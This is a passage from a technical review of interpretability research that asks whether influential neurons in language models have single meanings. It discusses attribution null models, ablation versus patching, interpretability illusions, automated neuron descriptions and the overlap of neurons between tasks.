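Ablating the features removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender, and choosing features by interpreting them worked as well as choosing them using labels. Marks and colleagues had also planned to choose neurons by interpreting them, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none.

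This is real evidence for learned features as a tool, but it is less clear that mixed neurons explain the difference. If the 55 neurons had carried both gender and profession, removing them should have made the classifier worse at judging profession. Instead it got better, though by less than with features. Gender may have been spread over more than 55 coordinates. Since most of these coordinates don't belong to a privileged basis, neurons might also do better if the same experiment were run on hidden activations, as they did in the agreement experiment.

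## Why a large effect may show influence and not meaning

In the experiment on professors and nurses, Marks and colleagues chose the 55 neurons with the largest effect on predicting gender. Most of the studies so far choose neurons in a similar way, and the influence-only view starts from this selection method. Ranking neurons by effect puts the most influential ones at the top whatever they encode, so finding a few influential neurons is little evidence of what they mean.

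### Sorting neurons by their effect

A small exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B illustrates the problem. It took one person about 20 hours, so its numbers are preliminary. The project ranked neurons by the simplest attribution score for a pair of prompts. In one test, both prompts ended in the same harmful request, but one began with some friendly conversation. Without the conversation, the model repeated the request, starting with "How". With it, the model started with "Well" and began to answer. Copying the activations of the 100 highest-ranked neurons from the prompt with the conversation into the prompt without it raised "Well" relative to "How" by 11.06 logits. Copying the activations of random neurons raised it by 0.05.

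A reader of the write-up objected that finding a small set of neurons with a large effect should not be surprising, because one could find such a set even if neurons were random, especially by sorting on the gradient. The reader asked for a specific claim instead, such as "neuron X does thing Y".

The project's author had two replies. One was that the ranking multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, which filters out neurons that have a large gradient but activate the same way in both contexts. This is true, but the product can still be large by chance.

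The other reply was that the top-ranked neurons were easier to read. Their highest peak within a prompt averaged 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns what the neurons respond to. But neurons with sharper peaks also tended to change more between prompts (the correlation was 0.39), so a ranking that places neurons higher when they change more will tend to select sharp peaks anyway. A neuron can also peak sharply without having a meaning that anyone can state.

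### A network in which no neuron is special

A simple null model, offered as an illustration and not a published result, shows how much sorting can achieve without any structure. Suppose that each of Llama's 458,752 neurons changes the logit difference by a random amount, which is the same on every prompt of the task. The amounts are independent, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add up. The total effect then comes from many small contributions, with no group of neurons dedicated to the task.

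The sum of $N$ such amounts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, which is about 677 here. So a model that does the task well might typically have a net effect of about 677 units in favour of the right answer. The positive amounts alone add up to about 183,000 units, and the negative ones cancel nearly all of that.

Because of this cancellation, a few neurons are enough to match the net effect. The $k$ largest effects add up to approximately

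$$S_k \approx N\,\varphi(t), \qquad \text{where } t \text{ satisfies } N\,(1-\Phi(t)) = k$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, $\Phi$ is the share of it below a given value, and $t$ is the smallest effect on the list. For $k = 190$, $t$ is about 3.34 and the average effect on the list is about 3.6, so the listed effects sum to about 685 units. Because effects add in this model, completeness is 1 minus faithfulness.

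| Neurons in the circuit, largest positive effects first | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 190 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | −3.6 |
| 10,000 | 35 | −34 |
| 229,376 (all the positive ones) | 270 | −269 |
| 458,752 (all neurons) | 1 | 0 |

A circuit of 190 neurons, 0.04 percent of the total, gets a perfect score on both measures. It also passes the usual checks. It has a much larger effect than a random set of 190 neurons, which typically has an effect of about 14 units, or 2 percent of the net effect. Held-out prompts don't reveal the problem either, because each neuron has the same effect on every prompt. If the effects are instead products of two independent, normally distributed variables, representing the change in activation and the slope, about 90 neurons are enough.

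The ratio of 11.06 to 0.05 in the Gemma project is therefore weaker evidence of meaning than it looks. Random neurons have an expected effect of zero, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large. It shows that the ranking found influential neurons, but the ranking would also find influential neurons in the null model.

Two tests could refute the null model. First, if the circuit consists of the neurons with the largest effects regardless of sign, the top 190 should include about as many negative effects as positive ones, and faithfulness should usually be within about 0.1 of zero. Second, if neurons are ranked by signed effect, faithfulness should rise well above 1 as the circuit grows and then come back down, though logit differences wouldn't reach 270 times their normal value because real networks aren't additive. If faithfulness reaches 1 and stays there, the neurons outside the circuit are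 not just cancelling each other's large effects.

### Checking the agreement neurons

The agreement circuit has about 200 neurons, uncomfortably close to the null model's 190. The match is partly luck, because Arora and colleagues count neurons separately at each of five tokens, and counted that way the null model would need about 400 of the 2.3 million candidates. But that is still the right order of magnitude, so the null model's predictions are worth checking.

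They say they took the nodes with the highest attribution, which could mean the highest signed scores or the largest absolute scores. In their list of neurons from a 500-node circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", negative scores appear in order of size among the positive ones. For example, −0.138 sits between 0.141 and 0.136. A ranking by signed score would have put the negative scores at the end, so this circuit was almost certainly ranked by absolute size. The null model predicts that a circuit ranked this way would fail.

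The scores also don't fit the null model. Of the 39 largest scores at the last noun, 34 are positive and 5 are negative. If each sign were a coin toss, at least 34 positives would occur about once in a million tries. Real neurons influence each other, so these odds shouldn't be taken literally, but the imbalance is large. The sizes of the scores also vary more than the null model predicts. The largest of the 39 is 0.516 and the smallest is 0.072, a ratio of about 7. The ratio would be about 1.2 if the scores followed a bell curve, and about 1.5 if they were products of two bell-curve variables.

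There is less evidence about overshoot. Arora and colleagues discuss their result at about 200 neurons but don't comment on larger circuits. The public benchmark on which they tested RelP penalises overshoot, because it averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of all sizes. But it covers only parts of the model larger than neurons, so it can't rule out overshoot among neurons.

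The simplest version of the objection fails for subject-verb agreement because the effect is concentrated in fewer neurons than chance would produce, and most of those neurons push in the same direction. We can't assume the same for other tasks. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept only neurons whose score exceeded a positive threshold, which is the kind of selection that can produce a large combined effect under the null model. They didn't report faithfulness for that circuit, and the main evidence for it is that steering the neuron groups produced the expected answers.

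A weaker version of the objection applies even to agreement. A few neurons could carry most of the effect because they write strongly into the output or act late in the network, and neither property would give them a clear meaning. The most influential neuron in the circuit, in layer 30 with a score of 0.516, is also one of the hardest to describe.

### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

Even a real and concentrated effect can have nothing to do with the content of the question. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capitals, with options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". He then chose 12 neurons from two layers according to how much the model's preference for the right letter fell when he set them to zero.

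By the usual standards, these neurons look like a circuit for the task. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin between the right letter and the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Their individual effects added up almost exactly to the combined effect. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. Zeroing the group also reduced the margin on rephrased questions, and cut it by 24 percent on ten new ones.

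He then replaced the same 12 neurons with values other than zero.

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Their average on other capital questions | about 0 |
| Their values on a question with the same right letter | about 0 |
| Their values on a question with the other right letter | +1% |

The neurons' activations explain the difference. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. Setting them to zero removed a signal that the model needed to answer but that was nearly the same whether the answer was Paris or Stockholm. Yavuz concludes that there is no evidence these neurons carry anything specific to the question.

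The neurons might still represent something that all the questions share, such as the fact that the prompt is a multiple-choice quiz. Testing this would require prompts that aren't quizzes. The study is also small, and choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours neurons with large constant activations. When Yavuz instead chose neurons by patching on two-step questions, inserting values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

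The result matters for larger studies that set neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation, which leaves constant signals in place, but Shilov and colleagues tested their communities with zeros. Removing the "always on" neurons beforehand probably excluded the most obvious cases. The community for "an" also passed almost only on prompts ending in "an", and a constant signal would probably matter on a wider range of prompts. Replacing the six neurons' activations with their values from other prompts would be a more direct test. The 28 addition neurons are less exposed to the problem because their activations rise and fall with the sum, as Feucht and colleagues showed.

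### Patching measures a difference, ablation a level

Zeroing and resampling disagree because they remove different things. If a neuron with activation $a$ contributes $\beta a$ to the score, replacing $a$ with $r$ changes the score by $\beta(r - a)$. Zeroing sets $r = 0$, so its effect depends on the neuron's activation level, while resampling takes $r$ from another prompt, so its effect depends on how much the activation differs between the two prompts. For Yavuz's neurons, the typical level was about 20 times the typical difference.

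Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that neither quantity bounds the other. His ablation edits the model's weights, but for a single component this has the same effect as overwriting the component's output. His example shows the opposite pattern from Yavuz's experiment.

In the example, a network chooses answer A if its score is positive and answer B if the score is negative. It correctly gives prompt B a score of −1. Two or more components each contribute −0.5 on prompt B and +1 on prompt A.

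| Intervention on one component, on prompt B | Change in the score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | B |
| Patch in its value from prompt A | +1.5 | +0.5 | A |
| Remove it | +0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching any one of the components flips the answer, but removing any one of them leaves it unchanged. A researcher would therefore call each component decisive after only patching, or dispensable after only ablating. Both measurements are correct, because patching tests whether a component can change the answer, while ablation tests whether the model can produce the answer without it.

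The theorem assumes that contributions add up and that removing one does not change the others. This assumption fails in real transformers. For example, removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and therefore its output. Khemais tested his predictions on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the simple theory predicted the network's behaviour less well where such interactions were larger. An apparently clean dividing line in the first 14 ablations disappeared when he added the other 25.

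Of the two measurements, the difference is more useful for inferring content, since a neuron has to distinguish the two prompts for patching to have an effect. But we can't infer from it which distinction the neuron makes, because "The parents" and "The parent" differ in the particular word and its ending as well as in grammatical number.

### An effect that the model doesn't normally produce

Patching can also produce an effect through a pathway that the model wasn't using. Makelov and colleagues described such a case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They patched along a direction in activation space, which changes many neurons at once in fixed proportions. Researchers often find the direction by optimisation, as Feucht and colleagues did with distributed alignment search.

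The problem arises when a direction mixes a *disconnected* component with a *dormant* one. The disconnected component varies between the two prompts, but the layer's output weights map it to zero. The dormant component could influence the answer, but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone has no effect, but patching along the mixture uses the variation in the disconnected component to change the value of the dormant one, which can then affect the answer.

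For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and only the second affects later layers. The activations are $(2, 0)$ on prompt A and $(0, 0)$ on prompt B, so the second neuron is inactive on both. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces B's component along that direction, which is 0, with A's, which is $\sqrt{2}$. The result is $(1, 1)$. The second neuron is now active and may change the answer, though patching either neuron alone, or the whole layer, would have had no effect.

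If a direction is $\cos\theta$ times the disconnected part plus $\sin\theta$ times the dormant part, the change in the output is proportional to $\cos\theta\,\sin\theta$, which is largest when the two parts are mixed equally, at 45 degrees. Optimising for large effects will therefore tend to find such mixtures where they exist. Llama's down-projection maps 14,336 activations to 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 dimensions of each layer's activation space are disconnected from the output and could supply the disconnected part.

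*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

A single neuron can also meet the formal definition of this problem, even though nobody optimises its direction and a patch inserts a value that the neuron really takes. Suppose the output is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, and both activations go from 0 on prompt B to 1 on prompt A. The output is 0 on both prompts because the neurons cancel, but patching only the first neuron's value from A into B changes the output to 1. The disconnected direction is $(1, 1)$, the dormant one is $(1, -1)$,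 and the first neuron's axis is an equal mixture of the two.

Whether to call this an illusion depends on the claim. The first neuron does push the output up on prompt A, but that push can't explain a difference in the model's answers, because there is no difference at the layer's output. The definition therefore identifies a way to be misled, but it also covers a neuron whose role could be described correctly.

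One precaution is to patch the whole layer and compare its effect with that of the smaller edit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison using figures from Makelov and colleagues for the task about which of two people receives an object. Patching their illusory direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8 percent. However, the direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for cancellation or dormant pathways, but it doesn't prove that the direction is illusory. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help either, because an edit along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activation vectors.

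### Neurons that respond without mattering

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a neuron with a clear meaning has to be influential, using image classifiers, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured each unit's *class selectivity*, which is high if the unit responds much more to one class of image than to the others, and then removed units to see how much they mattered. Selective and unselective units were about equally important. In early layers the selective ones tended to matter less, and in later layers selectivity was unrelated to importance.

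Later work complicated the result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed it for single units, but found signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial when many units are removed together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) discusses one possible explanation, that other units can compensate for a missing one. Selectivity may also matter early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that suppressing it then impaired learning, an effect that removing units from a finished network can't reveal.

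A recent study of radar images avoids some of these difficulties because the right output is known exactly. *Speckle* is a grainy noise that makes the same field look different in two radar images. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, added speckle to artificial scenes and studied how a vision model called SARMAE reconstructs hidden parts of the image. They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle. To try to repair the damage, they set these neurons to their activations on the clean image. Reconstruction got slightly worse, by 2.5 percent of the loss in quality the noise had caused.

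Singh and Krishna used attribution scores to choose a different set of 64 neurons, about 2 percent of the first MLP. On new scenes, repairing these neurons recovered 44.1 percent of the loss. When Singh and Krishna held the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values during the repair, 96.5 percent of the gain remained. So the neurons that best indicated the noise contributed almost nothing to the recovery.

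This also matters for the neuron view, because much of its evidence consists of descriptions that predict when a neuron fires. These descriptions can be accurate even for neurons that contribute little to the behaviour. To show convincingly that a neuron explains a behaviour, we need both an accurate description and an effect that fits it. One example is the neuron that makes Llama name a capital instead of a state.

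Singh and Krishna also used a control that could strengthen many neuron-patching results. They gave the 64 neurons clean activations from a *different* scene, scaled so that the edit was the same size. The correct scene's activations recovered 44.4 percent of the loss, while the wrong scene's made it 20.2 percent worse. The effect therefore depended on the information in the activations and not just on how strongly the neurons influence the output. Yavuz's 12 neurons lack this evidence. The result supports the claim that the 64 neurons together carry information about the scene, but it does not show what each one represents.

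## Whether the influential neurons keep one meaning outside the task

To find out what an influential neuron represents, researchers have to examine it on text unrelated to the task, where the neuron view and the feature view lead to different predictions. If neurons are usable units, a neuron that helps Llama choose between "are" and "is" should respond to something nameable wherever it is active, and changing it should not affect unrelated behaviour. If the neuron is a mixture of features, it should also fire on text that has nothing to do with grammatical number, and changing it may make the model perform worse on that text.

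Researchers need to test what a neuron responds to separately from what it affects. A neuron could fire on many kinds of text but affect the output on only one of them. Or it could respond only to plural nouns and still affect verbs, pronouns and much else.

### Describing every neuron in Llama

The quickest way to guess what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most. These passages show only the top of its range, where even a neuron shared by several features may be responding to a single dominant one. Bricken and colleagues instead drew examples from the whole range, which takes far more reading. A written description of the guess allows stricter tests, because researchers can use it to predict which new passages will activate the neuron and which outputs should change when they overwrite its activation.

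Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, developed the method used to generate Arora and colleagues' neuron descriptions. They spent about $21,000 describing all 458,752 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. To score a description, they gave it to a *simulator*, a language model that used it to predict the neuron's activations on 25 new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Twenty of the passages were chosen because they activate the neuron most strongly, and five were random.

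On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61. A human expert, who could revise each description to raise its score, averaged 0.55. A correlation of 0.61 means that the predictions account for about 37 percent of the variation in activity. But the simulator had been trained on similar descriptions, and when an ordinary language model replaced it, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automatic descriptions seem at least as good as a person's by this measure, but their absolute quality depends heavily on who or what reads them.

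A neuron's positive and negative sides were often related. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases like "east coast". Cammarata's audit counted the two sides separately, which is less of a concern if they are often related, but a neuron with related sides is still different from one with a single meaning.

The main limitation of these descriptions is that they cover a neuron's strongest activations, but a neuron may influence a task without being strongly active. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution scores sometimes have activations below the range they described. An influential neuron's description can therefore be accurate for passages that have nothing in common with the task. This may be true of neuron 10677, which singles out sums ending in 1 but has a description about the word "and" before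 lists. Choi and colleagues also found that some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on text with no biblical content, and suggest superposition as a possible cause.

### Errors that a high score can hide

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions came from an earlier project that included Cammarata. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

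One study checked descriptions of individual neurons for two kinds of error. In the first test, a language model listed words that fit each description and put them into sentences, and the neuron fired 64 percent of the time. In the second, the researchers collected text on which the neuron did fire, and the description fitted 50 percent of the time. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, described as responding to days of the week, fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

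A description with such errors can still score highly. Huang and colleagues show this with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five passages on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The active passages all contain "2000", which fits the description, so the scoring can reveal the mistake only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random ones will is about 0.5 percent. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong. Choi and colleagues also used five random passages, so their scores can miss such errors too.

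Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a neuron that fires strongly on years and very weakly on other things would do badly on their test. Someone who thinks weak activations hardly matter could accept these results and still hold that most neurons have one meaning. But that view doesn't account for a "four-digit years" neuron that doesn't fire on 2003.

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. In one task, GPT-2 XL had to convert a distance from miles to kilometres. They took the neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers and replaced their activations with those from a prompt with a different distance. If those neurons carry the number, the model should give the answer for the other distance. They ran similar tests for verb tense and capital cities, choosing neurons by description, at random, or by how well their activity tracked the relevant words in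 the test prompts.

Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activity on the test prompts did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by activity accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So the neurons' apparent meaning on general text was nearly useless for finding the ones that mattered for the task.

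This is strong evidence against the 2023 descriptions but weaker evidence against neurons as interpretable units. A neuron may represent numbers even if GPT-2 XL doesn't use it to convert miles to kilometres, and two neurons described as "numbers" may do different jobs, such as detecting a number and comparing two numbers. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues have since found such a task, in which changing one neuron switches Llama's answer from a capital to a state. They first picked neurons with high attribution scores and then selected those with relevant descriptions, so their success doesn't show that descriptions alone would have been enough to find the neuron.

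### One neuron in four collections of text

Whether a neuron appears to have one meaning also depends on which text the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave BERT sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and novels. For each unit, they read the ten most activating sentences from each source.

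Unit 221 looked easy to interpret on each source separately, but anyone who had seen only one source would have been confident in an incomplete interpretation. Its top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

Two people annotated sets of ten sentences for 25 units. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets, compared with 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

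Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT. Sentences from the same source lie close together in its activation space, so the most extreme sentences from different sources come from different regions. Nearby sentences also tend to resemble each other, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction will usually share something. Random directions showed a pattern 82 percent of the time, about as often as the units did.

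We can learn little about MLP neurons from that comparison, because its units were coordinates of BERT's last-layer sentence vector. The architecture gives those coordinates no special status, so we would expect them to look like random directions, whereas MLP neurons might not. But relying on one source of text is risky for both kinds of unit.

Combining the sources before picking the top passages doesn't remove the danger. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from two sources on the same unit, their activation ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one source activated the unit more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would contain nothing from the weaker source. It is safer to look at each source separately and to include the text on which the neuron seemed to matter. That text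 is easy to forget, because sentences written for an experiment on agreement are unlikely to be among the strongest activations in billions of words of web text.

### Different concepts at different strengths

A neuron that responds to several things might respond to each at a different strength. A later layer could then tell them apart, and a researcher might be able to remove one without the others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B using labelled text, such as news stories about sport or business. Their units are again coordinates of a layer's output vector, in this case the second-to-last layer's, and not MLP neurons.

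Haider and colleagues ranked the units by average absolute activation for each class of text. In GPT-2, the top 30 percent for positive film reviews and the top 30 percent for negative ones shared more than 60 percent of their units. They call a unit polysemantic if it is among the top units for more than one class. This criterion is easy to meet, because a unit that activates strongly on all text would be among the top units for every class, and a unit that represented film reviews in general would be among them for both kinds of review. The overlap shows that the top units aren't specific to a class, but not that they combine unrelated meanings.

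They then looked at how each unit's activations are distributed within a class and found roughly bell-shaped curves, with different averages for different classes. For a class with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they defined the unit's range as

$$[\,\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\,\sigma\,]$$

which covers about 99 percent of a bell curve. They compared two ways of making the model worse at recognising a class. One set the top units for that class to zero on every input, and the other did so only when the activation fell within the class's range. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

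| Model and text | Target class: always zeroed | Target class: zeroed within range | Other classes: always zeroed | Other classes: zeroed within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
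| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Zeroing within the range damaged the target class about as much and the other classes less. It also harmed Llama's general ability to predict text less. On the news task, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 instead of to 12.8.

Some of this follows from the design. Nearly all of the target class's activations fall within its own range, so the two methods do almost the same thing on that class. On other classes, the range method zeroes only some of what the other method zeroes. The size of the gap between the methods is informative because it reflects how often the other classes' activations fall outside the range. In GPT-2, the gap is large relative to the damage. In Llama, the other classes still lost between 48 and 66 points, so activation strength only partly separated the concepts.

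The overlap measurements are consistent with this. In GPT-2 on encyclopedia topics, two classes overlapped by less than a quarter in 67 percent of comparisons. In Llama the figure was 27 percent on the same topics and 4 percent on emotions. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fully disentangle the concepts.

The experiment zeroed 30 percent of the units in Llama and half of those in the other two models, so it doesn't concern small sets that carry most of an effect, but it is relevant to interpreting them. If a neuron's meaning depends on how active it is, researchers should check what it responds to at the activation levels it reaches during the task. Setting it to zero might also do more than remove a concept, because the lower activation could be within the range for another one.

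### Neurons shared between tasks

Researchers can also test how specific a set of neurons is without describing them, by checking whether the neurons that matter for one task also matter for others. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The tasks belong to four domains that depend on separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers. For each task, Han and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons by attribution score and kept the top 0.1 percent.

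Overlap, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. The second figure is low but well above the roughly 0.05 percent expected for two random lists of this length.

They then overwrote one task's neurons while the model did another task, using the neurons' values on the other prompt of the pair.

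| Domain of the overwritten neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing activations with averages or zeros gave similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to one kind of intervention. GPT-2, which represents words for objects and feelings but can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. This suggests that the full pattern doesn't come merely from shared vocabulary, such as physical tasks mentioning objects and social tasks mentioning feelings.

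This is some of the best evidence that influential neurons are specific, and it is strongest for language, the domain that includes subject-verb agreement. But the neurons are specific to a domain, which doesn't show that each has a single meaning. A neuron that served both agreement and an unrelated point of grammar would fit these results just as well. The test would also miss a neuron that served agreement and recognised a rare surname, because none of the 46 tasks would depend on the surname. Similarly, neuron $a$ in the two-neuron network described earlier looks specific until someone tests $f_2$.

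Influential neurons can also be specific to a task yet vary between examples of it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models and selected the top 10 percent of neurons on each of 1,000 examples per task. Only about 4 percent of the neurons selected on a typical example were also selected on at least half of the task's other examples. Removing these recurring neurons hurt their own task much more than removing another task's neurons did. The circuits for different tasks overlapped little, except for two closely related sets of science questions. When they used attention heads and whole MLPs instead of neurons, the same components recurred from example to example, but these were nearly the same for every task.

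The top 10 percent contains between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons in these models, so even 4 percent of it is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. There could therefore be a stable core of 200 neurons, like the one for agreement, alongside many that depend on the particular words in the example. Those other neurons can also have clear meanings, but the meanings would relate to the example rather than the task.

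Low overlap also needs a baseline, because rankings are noisy. When Li and Subramani ranked neurons for the *same* task with two standard methods, one of them RelP, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 16 percent. Two tasks could therefore share more neurons than their lists have in common. The interventions are better evidence than the overlap because they measure damage directly.

Other models don't all show the same separation between tasks' influential neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports little overlap among the top neurons for six instruction-following tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. But *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) finds that in two Gemma models at least 5 percent of the selected neurons were influential on all seven tasks tested, and concludes that some neurons have a general role.

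A neuron that appears on two tasks' lists may do something different in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about attention heads: the task may change both what a shared head responds to and how later parts of the model use its output. This objection doesn't apply to the addition neurons, because Feucht and colleagues showed that these neurons read and write the same quantities for months, hours and plain sums.

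### One concept or several

People could disagree about how many meanings a neuron has even with complete data on when it fires. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counts meanings automatically. One language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most and lists every plausible trigger. Another splits the list into simple conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording or content. The system then rewrites each group's description several times, using feedback on how well the description predicts the neuron's activity.

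The average neuron had between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.52 in Llama. Of the four Llama layers tested, layer 10 had the most meanings per neuron and the lowest scores. Choi and colleagues' scores are also lowest near that layer, so neurons there seem harder to describe.

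The number of meanings is less reliable, because the first step deliberately keeps every possible trigger and the clustering decides which ones to merge. *NeuronScope* mainly compares its system with the same system without the rewriting, so it doesn't test whether five descriptions predict a neuron better than one good description. A different counting rule can also give a very different result. Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, merged learned features with related descriptions before counting, and found that fewer than 5 percent of neurons in two small models were polysemantic.

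The choice of rule is easy to overlook when neurons are described in everyday language. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30 percent of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One description is about pizza and related food items, and they ask whether that includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A vaguer description will seem to fit more of the neuron's activity. This makes it especially hard to assess Goodfire's claim that most apparent polysemanticity is really generalisation, since a sufficiently imaginative reader can find a link between almost any two triggers.

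The most direct way to check whether a neuron has one meaning is to test the proposed concept on cases that nobody used in forming it, including near misses. For example, Arora and colleagues' neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. If it represents plurality, it should fire on "children" and on "sheep" in "these sheep", but not on "news" or "lens". A description that merely lists known triggers should fail on new cases, because a mixture of triggers gives no basis for predicting others. The test should include weak activations and text from several sources, and should count false predictions as well as misses, so that a vague description doesn't score well just by covering everything.

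Researchers could also trace what activates the neuron in each case. If "diy" and "do it yourself" activate it through the same earlier neurons, that is evidence that the neuron represents a single concept. If each phrase activates it through different inputs, the neuron is more likely to represent a mixture of concepts, though it could still be a useful "either-or" detector. Researchers could start with Knittel and Pfister's short lists of inputs, but they would also need to check the rare inputs that the ranking can miss.

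Whether a neuron has one meaning also depends on its effects. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron looks like a mixture from its inputs alone, but predicting the name John is one function. If a neuron mixes meanings, we would expect later layers to need other neurons to tell which meaning applies, as the two-neuron network needs $b$ to distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$. One could test this by holding the suspected partner neurons fixed and checking whether the model still treats the two triggers differently.

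How often the triggers occur together is also a clue to whether they share one meaning, because superposition tends to combine features that rarely coincide, while related things tend to appear in the same texts. The clue can mislead, though. French and German seldom occur in the same sentence, but a neuron that responded to both might represent "European languages other than English".

If Cammarata is right that a neuron came to detect "do it yourself" by extending what it already detected, versions of the model saved earlier in training should show the intermediate steps in order. If the neuron is instead a mixture produced by a shortage of space, the second trigger could appear without those steps. Researchers have already followed the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B through training, and they could use the same saved versions to check when each neuron in the circuit acquired each trigger.

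## Redundant neurons and alternative sets

A neuron can have one clear meaning and still be dispensable, because other neurons may perform the same function. So when an experiment finds a small set of neurons that accounts for a behaviour, that set might be the mechanism, or it might be one of several sets that would account for it equally well.

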